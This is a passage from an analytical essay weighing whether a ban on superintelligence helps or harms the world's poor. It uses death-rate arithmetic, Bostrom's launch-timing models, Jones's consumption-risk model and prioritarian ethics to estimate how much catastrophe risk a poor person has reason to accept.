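| Chad | 11 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Uganda's low bar doesn't mean Ugandans are especially healthy. Crude death rates aren't adjusted for age, so countries with many old people have high rates (Our World in Data, 2024). Europe's rate of 11.4 is well above Africa's, although Europeans live about 15 years longer. About 21 per cent of Europeans are 65 or over, compared with about 4 per cent of Africans.

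The value of s is harder to settle than the death rate. For the poor, it is the share of deaths that the new medicine could prevent in people who receive it, multiplied by the chance that they receive it (the reach). If the medicine could prevent 60 per cent of deaths and reach is 40 per cent, s is 24 per cent, close to the quarter used here. If reach is only 10 per cent, s falls to 6 per cent and Africa's bar falls to about 0.05 points. Poor people die more often of things that medicine can prevent, which raises s, but they are less likely to get the medicine, which lowers it.

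Counting deaths also ignores years of life lost. A two-year-old with malaria and a man of 90 with heart failure each count as one death. Counting years instead means multiplying the bar by the years an averted death would add, then dividing by the average years extinction would take from each person. With Bostrom's figure of 40 years for extinction, and 10 years for an elderly patient, the bar falls from 0.19 points to about 0.05. For a small child with 60 years left, it rises to about 0.29.

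During a long ban, a growing share of deaths will occur in old age. *Growing or shrinking?* (Global Issues, 2024) reports that the UN expects over half of all deaths to occur at 80 or above by the late 2050s, up from 17 per cent in 1995. The poorest countries will probably be the last to see that change. But if superintelligence could stop ageing, an old patient might gain as many years as a child, which is why Barnett considers deaths from old age as bad as deaths in war. Extinction would then also be a greater loss, because everyone would lose those extra years.

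### What a diffusion lag does to the count

If cures always take the same time to reach poor countries, that lag doesn't shorten the delay a ban causes. As with the malaria vaccine earlier, it only moves the deaths to later years. A supporter of a ban might still say that a few more years make little difference because the poor would have waited decades for the cures anyway. But suppose a ban holds superintelligence back from year 5 to year 15, and its cures take 20 years to reach poor countries. The ban then kills the people whom the cures would have saved between years 25 and 35, instead of between years 5 and 15 if there were no lag.

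A man who falls ill in year 30 dies of something a clinic would otherwise have treated, and he may be a child today or not yet born. A long lag therefore shrinks the loss for someone who counts only people alive now, but anyone who cares about poor people whenever they live has no such reason to discount it.

The following table applies this to Africa, on the assumption that deaths stay at 11.9 million a year and that superintelligence would avert a quarter of them, or about 3 million a year. Annual deaths would probably rise, though, because Africa's population is growing.

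| Case | Cures arrive without a ban | Cures arrive after a ten-year delay | Deaths caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | Year 5 | Year 15 | 30 million |
| Lag of 20 years | Year 25 | Year 35 | 30 million |
| Lag of 20 years, half the reach | Year 25 | Year 35 | 15 million |
| Lag of 20 years, but other progress has already prevented half these deaths | Year 25 | Year 35 | 15 million |
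| Lag shrinks from 20 years to 15 during the delay | Year 25 | Year 30 | 15 million |

A delay causes fewer deaths if the benefits of superintelligence would reach few people, or if people make progress by other means during the ban. For instance, they might use permitted AI to find a vaccine, or they might build roads and clinics that let a later cure spread faster.

People often raise the slowness of medical trials here too, as a reader did in a comment on *The Costs of Caution*, an essay about this trade-off. If trials would take as long after a ban as before it, they are part of the lag and don't reduce the death toll. But if trials would make superintelligence prevent fewer deaths than its supporters expect, both s and the toll are lower.

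### Deaths that known remedies could prevent

Many poor people die of things that doctors already know how to prevent. Six of the ten leading causes of death in low-income countries are preventable infectious diseases, according to the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group. Nearly five million children a year die before they turn five. Sixty per cent of these deaths occur in sub-Saharan Africa, and half occur in six countries (Nigeria, India, DR Congo, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Niger), according to *2024 Under 5 Child Mortality*. Bed nets, vaccines and rehydration salts would save many of these children, and some programmes save a life for a few thousand dollars.

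Money and effort have reduced deaths before. Deaths of children under five have fallen by 63 per cent since 1990. AIDS deaths fell from nearly 5,500 a day at their peak in 2004 to about 1,700 a day by the time of the ONE Campaign's count, largely because donors and governments paid for drugs that had existed since the 1990s.

In 2025 the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and several European governments cut their aid budgets. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* that the American cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. They inferred the effect of aid from how death rates changed in countries that received more or less of it, a rough method, and assumed that the steep cuts would last. The Gates Foundation separately projected that child deaths would rise by about 200,000 in 2025,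 the first increase this century.

Fourteen million deaths over six years is about 2.3 million a year, not far below the 3 million a year in the African calculation. Restoring the aid would require no new science and carry no risk of extinction. Anyone who opposes a ban for the sake of the world's poor should arguably be at least as concerned about the aid budget.

This doesn't cancel the harm of a ban. Governments could restore aid with or without a ban, and a ban wouldn't itself fund any. If donors keep giving too little, a technology that made prevention ten times cheaper would save people who now die for lack of aid. But the unfunded remedies do show that s may be low. When a child dies because she has no bed net, which costs a few dollars, a new cure may fail to reach her for the same reason.

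### What Golden Rice teaches about such estimates

Economists have tried before to count the victims of a delayed technology. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had engineered Golden Rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds children and makes infections such as measles deadlier. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice, and no country let farmers grow it commercially until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court halted cultivation in 2024.

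Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India over a decade. The estimate includes years lost to blindness and illness as well as early death. Even if the entire loss came from the deaths of small children who would each have lived another 60 years, it would amount to about 24,000 deaths.

Wesseler and Zilberman treated Golden Rice as available from the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in developing countries, disputed this in 2016. Breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as well as the rice farmers already grew, so Stone and Glover thought it was wrong to blame activists for the delay. The first version also contained little beta-carotene, and scientists didn't announce a much richer one until 2005. Vitamin A deficiency among young children in the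 Philippines fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to about 15 per cent in 2008 without Golden Rice. The country had been giving children vitamin A capsules, among other measures.

An estimate of the deaths from delaying superintelligence could go wrong in the same ways. It depends on judgments about when the cures would have been ready, whether people would have used them, and how many would have been saved by something else. But the comparison fails in one important respect, because hardly anyone thought Golden Rice could kill everyone. There was far less risk to weigh against the children it might have saved.

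### Whether withholding a cure is a harm

Some people accept that a ban would lead to deaths but deny that it would harm anyone. They argue that a cancer patient has a complaint against the factory that gave him the disease, but not against a scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure. Barnett replies that if a gunman stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, the gunman has harmed the patient. Barnett thinks a government that forbids companies to develop the means of a cure is more like the gunman than the retired scientist.

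The surgeon's case would be closer to a ban on superintelligence if the operation also had some chance of killing everyone in the hospital. It might then be right to stop the operation, even though the patient would die without it.

Whether a ban harms a patient or merely fails to help him matters less than it seems when judging if the ban is good or bad for the poor, because he dies either way. If harm does deserve extra weight, the same test has to apply to the developers, who would be exposing people in Malawi to a risk of death without their consent. Counting each death in an AI catastrophe twice, because somebody caused it, would lower the bar from 0.19 points to about 0.1.

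### How much risk a year of delay removes

Nobody knows how much safer a year of delay would make superintelligence. Barnett doubts that even a long delay would cut the risk by more than a tiny amount. Others think a well-timed slowdown of five years could halve it. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, halving it removes one percentage point a year, about five times the 0.19 points needed for a delay to prevent more deaths than it causes. If the risk starts at 1 per cent, halving it removes only 0.1 points a year, and the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Two people who agree that safety research would halve the risk can therefore still disagree about the ban, because they disagree about how large the risk is to begin with.

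*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Its inputs come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the chance of permanently losing control of AI at 75 per cent over 18 months of full-speed development. In one version, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path up to a year late, and uses any computing power left over for more safety work. The chance of permanently losing control falls to 8 per cent, a cut of 67 percentage points, which is about 350 times the bar.

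The 75 per cent comes from a worked example, however, and as Gan says, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. He also separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of having existing models in use. A pause removes the danger of building a stronger model while it lasts, but people still face the danger from existing ones. Slowing down without a pause spreads the same advances over more months, so people spend longer exposed to the models already in use. The extra time helps only if researchers use it to reduce the danger by more than the longer exposure adds.

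McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it could also leave people exposed to those threats for longer. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise. The break-even calculation should therefore subtract any increase in other risks from the reduction in AI risk.

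The longer a ban lasts, the more risk it has to remove to make up for the deaths during the delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, says that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and it defends a halt that could last for decades. If a quarter of deaths are avertable, a five-year pause has to remove about 1 percentage point of risk, and a 30-year ban nearly 6. If researchers make the easiest discoveries first, the last ten years of that ban could lead to more deaths than they prevent, even though the first ten were well worth it.

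A delay can increase the average number of years people live even if it makes superintelligence no safer, because everyone lives a little longer before the danger comes. Suppose the chance of extinction is p whether or not superintelligence arrives a year later. The delay gives each person p extra years on average. It also takes away (1 − p) × s × d × 40 years per person, if each averted death would have added 40 years of life. With s at one quarter, the gain exceeds the loss whenever p is above about 7 per cent. This leaves out other benefits superintelligence might bring, such as higher incomes. When the first calculation in this report included those benefits, a five-year delay that left a 20 per cent risk unchanged came out slightly worse than the race.

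## Find how much risk a poor person has reason to accept

A death count measures the effect on a whole population. A poor woman can also ask what would be best for her alone, including how much risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is worth accepting for the benefits she might get.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk everyone now alive has reason to accept. He adopts the person-affecting view, whose implications he had left unsettled in 2003. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a player who refuses to pull the trigger is safe, whereas people who refuse superintelligence still die of disease and old age.

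### Launching now or never

In his simplest model there are two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. If it goes well, medicine improves so much that people's yearly chance of dying drops and stays low. Launching raises a person's quality-adjusted life expectancy (the years she can expect, each weighted by how good it is) if:

Risk of death at launch < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

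Here m₀ is her chance of dying in any year without superintelligence, and m₁ is her yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. The quality of a year of her life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Someone with the same chance m of dying every year can expect to live 1 ÷ m more years. Her expected remaining years, weighted by their quality, are therefore q₀ ÷ m₀ without a launch and q₁ ÷ m₁ after a successful one. Launching is worthwhile if the chance of success multiplied by q₁ ÷ m₁ exceeds q₀ ÷ m₀.

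Bostrom assumes 40 more years of life without superintelligence, roughly the world average. He supposes that after a successful launch, rejuvenating medicine permanently keeps everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. This gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the threshold is 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97 per cent. If the medicine adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold is 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also becomes twice as good.

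The threshold is higher for people with fewer years to lose. For a gain of 20 years, it is 57 per cent for a woman of 60 with 15 years left, 29 per cent for the 20-year-old in the earlier calculations, and 24 per cent for a child with 62 years left.

The 97 per cent figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy under these assumptions, not what risk is worth running. Bostrom said so to a critic who had confused the two, and added that the simple model ignores much else. The model also compares launching now only with never launching. If waiting a year would halve the risk, launching at once would be a bad choice even at a 10 per cent risk.

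### Waiting for a safer launch

In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year that people wait. In the basic version, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19 per cent, because the deaths during another year of waiting would then outweigh the further reduction in risk. If the risk halves every year, it is best to wait until it reaches about 3 per cent, which takes only 3.9 years starting from 50 per cent.

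The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Version of the model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life afterwards is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
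| Also, people are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future, has a larger effect than the table suggests. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 is worth about 18, so the now-or-never threshold falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because delay makes those better years count for less.

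Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom represents this reluctance by giving each extra year slightly less value than the one before, at a rate health economists have estimated from people's choices. In the case of 40 years against 60, this lowers the threshold from 33 per cent to 26.

Long delays are best when the risk starts high and falls slowly. With a starting risk of 80 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay is 14 years in the basic version and about 32 in the last one. If safety research achieves nothing and the risk stays at 80 per cent, it is best never to launch in the last version. So someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could accept Bostrom's whole method and still support a ban.

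Bostrom favours moving quickly until superintelligence is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, since researchers could study the real system. His plan assumes that the system stays under control while they study it, which people who want a ban doubt. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, which matter when comparing kinds of ban.

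A person also loses less by waiting if death rates are falling for other reasons. Bostrom's example is an anti-ageing treatment found without superintelligence, but for a poor person better clinics and vaccines could have some of the same effect. Suppose ordinary progress would give her 50 more years instead of 40, and superintelligence would still give her only 60. The threshold then halves to 17 per cent.

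### Adding the chance that the benefits reach her

In all these models, everyone receives the new medicine. Bostrom says that whether people in some countries would benefit more than others is outside the paper's scope. A poor person can't leave it out. Let L₀ be the years she has left without superintelligence, L₁ the years she has if its benefits reach her, and r the reach. If the benefits miss her, she still has L₀. Leaving quality aside, her threshold becomes:

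1 − L₀ ÷ (r × L₁ + (1 − r) × L₀)

The table starts from 40 years. The middle column stands for a treatment that slows ageing a good deal without stopping it.

| Reach | Benefits give her 60 years | 100 years | 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 60% | 97% |
| 60% | 23% | 47% | 95% |
| 20% | 9% | 23% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 7% | 63% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 25% |

If superintelligence would bring better treatment for ordinary diseases, a poor person with a one-in-five chance of getting it should accept a risk of at most 9 per cent. If it would bring 1,400 years of life, the low chance of benefiting hardly matters, and she should accept a risk as high as 87 per cent. If the benefits took 20 years to reach her, she might die first, so the highest risk she should accept would fall to about 6 per cent in the first case but only to about 80 per cent in the second.

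Her answer therefore depends on whether extreme life extension is possible and would reach people like her. Suppose she expects her life to go on as before unless superintelligence both discovers such medicine and delivers it to her. A chance of less than one in a hundred that it will do both is enough to justify a 20 per cent risk of death. But nobody can tell whether the true chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

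At the 87 per cent threshold, she would have an 87 per cent chance of dying at the launch, a 10 per cent chance of an ordinary life and less than a 3 per cent chance of a very long one. This strange gamble looks attractive only because the average counts a year in the distant future as much as next year. With Bostrom's 3 per cent discount rate, the threshold drops to 14 per cent, and she would need a joint chance of nearly one in three to justify a 20 per cent risk.

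Even if the medicine reaches her, 1,400 years may be too generous. Most deaths among young adults in rich countries come from accidents, violence and suicide, which rejuvenation wouldn't stop. If roads, crime and childbirth made her yearly chance of dying three times as high as Bostrom assumes, she could expect about 470 years. Bostrom regards his figure as conservative because he expects superintelligence to make these dangers rarer too. At 470 years and a reach of 20 per cent, the undiscounted threshold is still 68 per cent.

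The first two columns are relevant for someone who finds lives of several centuries too speculative to plan around. In those columns, the limit is between 2 and 23 per cent at a reach of 5 to 20 per cent, before any discounting.

### What extra income is worth to someone who has little

These thresholds mostly concern length of life, but a poor person might gain even more from a higher income. Bostrom thinks poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than comfortable people do, since they have less to lose and more to gain. We can quantify this with a model by the economist Charles Jones.

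In the first version of it, which Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, describes as deliberately simple, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. It pays to continue for as long as

v < g ÷ δ

where g is the growth from another year of use and δ is the added risk. The remaining term, v, is what a year of life is worth to someone, measured in years of her own consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year on average, and the usual estimates value a year of their lives at around $250,000, so for them v is about 6. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, they should continue until they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

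How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Americans should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich at a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. Jones also tries a curve on which each doubling adds half as much as the last, so well-being has a ceiling. Americans should then stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have accepted a risk of 4 per cent. Jones made up both of his risk rates to illustrate the model. At the higher rate, 2 per cent a year, Americans should not start using the AI on either curve.

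Jones notes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble but gives no figure for them, so we calculate one here. Someone on $3.00 a day consumes about $1,100 a year, or 2.7 per cent of the American average. On the logarithmic curve, her v is 6 + ln(0.027), or about 2.4. She gains from the AI as long as each percentage point of extinction risk comes with at least 2.4 points of growth in her own consumption, whereas the average American needs 6.

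The steeper curve doesn't make sense at this level, because it makes v negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $16 a day. That would mean everyone at the poverty line would be better off dead. The error comes from fitting the curve to Americans and then applying it to people it was never meant to describe. As a rough fix, the last row of the table keeps the shape of the steeper curve but starts it from a v of 2.4 at the poverty line.

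| Person and curve | Total risk worth accepting at 1% a year | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average American, logarithmic | 33% | None |
| Average American, steeper | 4% | None |
| Poverty line, logarithmic | 53% | 41% |
| Poverty line, steeper, repaired | 11% | 11% |

On either curve, the poor person has reason to accept more risk than the American. The curve determines whether she should accept a risk of about a tenth or about a half, and nobody has settled which curve fits people at the poverty line.

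Jones also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, and the comparison can reverse if the poor person's grows more slowly. If world consumption grew by 10 per cent a year but hers grew by only 2, she would get 2 points of growth for each point of risk, less than the 2.4 she needs, so she should want the AI switched off. The average American, whose consumption would grow by the full 10 per cent, should want it left on.

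The second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start, after which AI permanently raises growth from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent. On the logarithmic curve, an average American should accept a risk of at most about 36 per cent, and someone at the poverty line about 54 per cent. If the poor person has only a 20 per cent chance of sharing in the faster growth, her limit falls to 19 per cent. She would need about a 49 per cent chance of sharing in it to have reason to accept as much risk as an American who is certain to benefit. The argument that poor people should accept more risk therefore works only if roughly half of them can expect to share in the gains.

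Longer lives also make a large difference here. On the steeper curve, an average American should accept a one-off risk of up to 4.9 per cent for the faster growth, and only 7.1 per cent even for infinite consumption, because well-being has a ceiling. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit for faster growth rises to 29 per cent. Jones explains that extra years of life are in the same units as the risk of extinction, so they don't lose value as people get richer. He leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added it in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of the model, and found, after correcting an error in the code, that a pause is best in some cases.

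### What a person cares about besides her own years

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it counts only people alive today and reduces their interests to the length and pleasantness of their lives. Häggström also cares about future generations. He suspects that most people, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would run for a chance of living to 1,000, would refuse to take the question seriously. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey on this.

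Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to deflect criticism. If anyone attacks the case for haste, Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral view. The accusation has some merit. The paper disclaims support for any particular policy, yet its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on a view that ignores future people.

In the online discussion that followed, Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a sounder position, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He added that governments already act more as if they were serving their present citizens than all future people, and that they care rather little about people now alive in other countries. That description is fair, but someone in rural Niger has no reason to want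 AI policy that neglects people in other countries.

Several critics complained that the model omits a parent's wish for her children to live and for her community to go on after her. Bostrom partly anticipated this. He argues that parents who love their children have reason to want a later and safer launch, but grown children who love their ageing parents have reason to want an earlier one, and the two might roughly cancel out. That may be true across a whole population, but a 35-year-old mother with four small children and one surviving parent has more reason to want a later launch, and households like hers are common where half of the poor are under 18.

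His answer also leaves out the survival of a community. He counts the end of a village as the sum of the years its living members lose, and gives no weight to its language, its land or the grandchildren they expected. One critic illustrated this by imagining a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. A person who didn't know which group she would be in would face the same odds as in a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the certain massacre monstrous, yet the gamble is arguably worse, because if it fails nobody is left to carry anything on. Bostrom replied that his simple model ignores how unequally people fare, which many think matters in itself. Jones, whose model also treats the two cases alike, concedes that people who see them differently may want lower limits on risk.

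Even a modest concern for later generations justifies a much longer wait. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a person who cares only about her own expected years should want a launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 19 per cent. If she would give up a tenth of those expected years for her descendants, she can wait nearly 20 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent.

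Other critics pointed to outcomes worse than an early death, such as a few owners of AI permanently subjugating everyone else. Bostrom's models don't include such outcomes. A person who would find that life as bad as dying should add its probability to the risk of death before comparing the total with her threshold.

Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. He would not require unanimity, which would amount to a permanent prohibition. A majority requirement would give poor people a say, which neither model does. But people below the international poverty line are about a tenth of humanity, so a solid majority could approve the risk without their support.

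## Decide how much extra weight the worst-off receive

The calculations so far gave a year of life the same weight no matter who lived it. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view strengthens the case for developing superintelligence soon.

### Bostrom's argument for speed

Bostrom's view that poor people have less to lose and more to gain also applies to the sick and the old, many of whom would die while waiting for better odds. If policymakers give these groups' interests extra weight, the best launch date comes earlier.

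Age complicates the argument, because people in poor countries are young on average and young people have more time to wait. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. Bostrom notes that the gap is much smaller in the average number of years people now alive have left, but he says people in the poorest countries still have fewer.

He seems to be wrong about at least some regions. *Stationary Population Dynamics Reveal a Structural Typology of Global Aging*, a preprint by Carey and Rao (2025), compares the years people have lived with the years they have left. In Europe, the average number of years lived overtook the average number left around 1980. In Africa, people still have more years left than they have lived, and the preprint projects that the two averages will converge only around 2060, with a gap remaining even in 2100. A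 15-year-old in Western Africa can expect about 51 more years, according to *List of world regions by life expectancy*, although life expectancy at birth there is only 58. The median West African is about 18, so has roughly 48 years left, while the median European is about 42 and has fewer than 40. The poorest West Africans die younger than average, but they would have to lose most of a decade to have as few years left as Europeans. A poor person's main reason for haste is therefore her low standard of living rather than a shortage of time.

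The length of a life can also affect who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers four ways of counting it.

| What makes a person better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to come | Old people | Earlier |
| More years already lived | Young people | Later |
| A longer life in total | People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
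| Reaching about 70, with little value in years after that | People who may die before 70 | Considerably later |

Bostrom rejects counting only the years already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and one dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. He also rejects the idea that a life is full at about 70. He thinks the idea appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would relieve. Even under present conditions, most old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

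Counting total lifespan holds up best against these objections. In rich countries it gives extra weight to older people, because the young can expect to live longer thanks to decades of medical progress. In poor countries many children die early, so newborns can expect shorter lives than young adults. Bostrom says the net effect isn't obvious, so his argument from lifespan is incomplete for the global poor, about half of whom are children.

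### What prioritarians believe

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the view its best-known statement in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He compared being badly off to being at high altitude, where people find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down. Similarly, a benefit to a woman on $3.00 a day matters more because her life is going badly, not because other people's lives are going better.

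Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, but they don't think inequality is bad in itself. Suppose superintelligence made the rich much richer and did nothing for the poor, at no risk to anyone. Someone who objects to inequality itself would see something good in a ban that prevented this, but a prioritarian would not, because the ban would help nobody. Parfit's main objection to valuing equality for its own sake is that it implies something good has happened when the better-off lose what they have and nobody gains. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be an extreme example, since it would end inequality.

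A dollar adds more to a poor person's well-being than to a rich person's, and Jones's model already accounts for this. Giving priority to the worst-off is also separate from this effect. A prioritarian first works out how much well-being each person gains, then gives the gain more weight if the person is badly off. Anyone who unknowingly uses the same curve for both steps will count the effect twice.

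Parfit doesn't say how much extra weight the worse-off should get, and thinks we have to use our judgement. *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2023) illustrates the view by taking the square root of each person's welfare. A person with welfare 10 contributes √10, or about 3.2, to the total, and a person with welfare 40 contributes √40, or about 6.3. With these weights, a small benefit to the person at 10 matters twice as much as the same benefit to the person at 40.

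### Where to apply the weight in a gamble

When the outcome is uncertain, a prioritarian must choose whether to apply the extra weight ex ante or ex post. Ex ante prioritarians calculate each person's expected welfare, then give extra weight to people for whom it is low. Ex post prioritarians give extra weight to people who are badly off in each possible outcome, then average over the outcomes. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about superintelligence.

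Suppose there is one poor person with welfare 10 and one rich person with welfare 40, and a permanent ban would leave them there. If superintelligence succeeds, both rise to 60. If it causes a catastrophe, both fall to 0. Let p be the chance of catastrophe. The highest acceptable risk is the value of p that makes the gamble exactly as good as the ban:

Plain utilitarianism: 10 + 40 = (1 − p) × (60 + 60)

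Ex ante: √10 + √40 = 2 × √(60 × (1 − p))

Ex post: √10 + √40 = (1 − p) × 2 × √60

The answers are 58 per cent under plain utilitarianism, which gives no one extra weight, 62.5 per cent under ex ante priority and 39 per cent under ex post priority. Bostrom's claim that giving priority to the worst-off favours speed therefore holds only on the ex ante form. He seems to mean that form, since he argues from what each group can expect.

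The two forms give different results because the worst-off are different people in each. Ex ante, the worst-off person is the poor person under a ban, so a gamble that improves her prospects gets extra weight. Ex post, the worst-off are the victims of a catastrophe, including the rich. Stronger priority widens the gap between the results. If we use logarithms instead of square roots, the ex ante limit on risk rises to 67 per cent, but the ex post form allows no risk at all, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

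The example exaggerates how much priority for the worst-off matters to a global decision, because half of its people are poor. If one person in ten were poor, as in the real world, the limits would be 38 per cent on plain utilitarianism, 40 per cent with ex ante weighting and 22 per cent with ex post weighting. The ex ante weighting would add less than two points, and it also adds less if poor people's lives improve under a ban. If the example again has one poor person and one rich one, but ordinary progress and the AI that a ban still allows raise the poor one to 20, the limits are 50, 51 and 30 per cent. All these figures compare launching now with never launching, so a chance to wait for better odds would lower them.

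### Problems with each form

The ex post form can reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects. In an example by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Alexandrie discusses, one policy gives two people welfare of 36 and 49 for certain. Another gives both 100 or both 4, with equal chances. The gamble is better for both in expectation, at 52 each, and always leaves them equal. But the ex post form chooses the certain policy, because the square roots of their welfare add up to 13 under that policy and to 12 on average under the gamble.

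Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, who defend prioritarianism, accept that it can favor an option that is worse for everyone in expectation. They don't see why Ord's example should trouble prioritarians any further, since prioritarians don't think inequality is bad in itself.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object to priority using a choice that affects only one person. According to *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases* (Algander and Reisner, 2016), Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it is always permissible to do what gives that person the highest expected welfare, but that priority implies otherwise. If the poor person in our example were the only one affected, the gamble would raise her expected welfare at any risk below 83 per cent, but the ex post form of priority would reject it at any risk above 59 per cent.

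An ex post prioritarian could reply that most people would hesitate to take an 80 per cent chance of death. But Bostrom's models already allow for this reluctance. If a person's welfare figures also include it, ex post weighting adds further caution that she may not share.

The ex ante form avoids this problem. As the essay *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* explains, it lets a person risk great suffering for great happiness in her own life, without letting anyone impose great suffering on her to make somebody else happy. (How far it protects her depends on how much weight it gives the badly off.)

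But the ex ante form can make a planner go back on a plan that was good for everyone. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (2022) proves this in general, and we can adapt the proof to superintelligence. Imagine two poor people, each at 10. If superintelligence succeeds, it will raise one of them to 60 and leave the other at 10, with equal chances for each. At a 70 per cent risk of catastrophe, each has an expected welfare of 10.5, so the ex ante form approves the launch. Then the planner learns that the benefits would go to the person who lives near a city and not to the one in a remote village. The villager's expected welfare drops to 3, and the ex ante form now rejects the launch. It would also reject the launch if the benefits were going to the villager instead. A planner who follows it would therefore cancel whichever person stood to benefit, leaving both at 10,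 although each had an expected welfare of 10.5 from the launch before the news.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a third form. For each outcome, we find the level of welfare that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then we average those levels. For the poor person at 10 and the rich one at 40, that level is 22.5. Alexandrie shows that this form gives priority to the worse-off without the added aversion to risk, so the gamble is the better choice under it in Ord's example. In our example, it gives the same 62.5 per cent as the ex ante form.

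However, the score under Fleurbaey's form depends on whether people fare well or badly together. A coin toss that leaves two people both at 60 or both at 0 gives each person the same odds as one that always leaves one of them at 60 and the other at 0, but Fleurbaey's form scores the first at 30 and the second at 15. It would rank a gamble that might end humanity above the certain death of half the people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves will find this hard to accept.

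All three forms have serious problems. The ex ante form best fits the question of whether a ban serves poor people's interests, since it doesn't override what is better for each of them in expectation. But it needs separate, honest estimates of each person's prospects, because a villager whom the benefits will probably not reach doesn't have the same prospects as someone in the capital. If a verdict on a ban holds only on the ex ante form, it depends on a disputed choice about risk as well as on concern for the poor.

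### If the rich take the gains

Bostrom's argument depends on the poor sharing in the gains from success, but he leaves aside who would receive them. Suppose instead that a successful launch leaves the poor person at 10 and raises the rich one to 110. The total is still 120, so the risk limit under plain utilitarianism stays at 58 per cent. The ex ante limit falls to 52 per cent and the ex post limit to 30.5 per cent.

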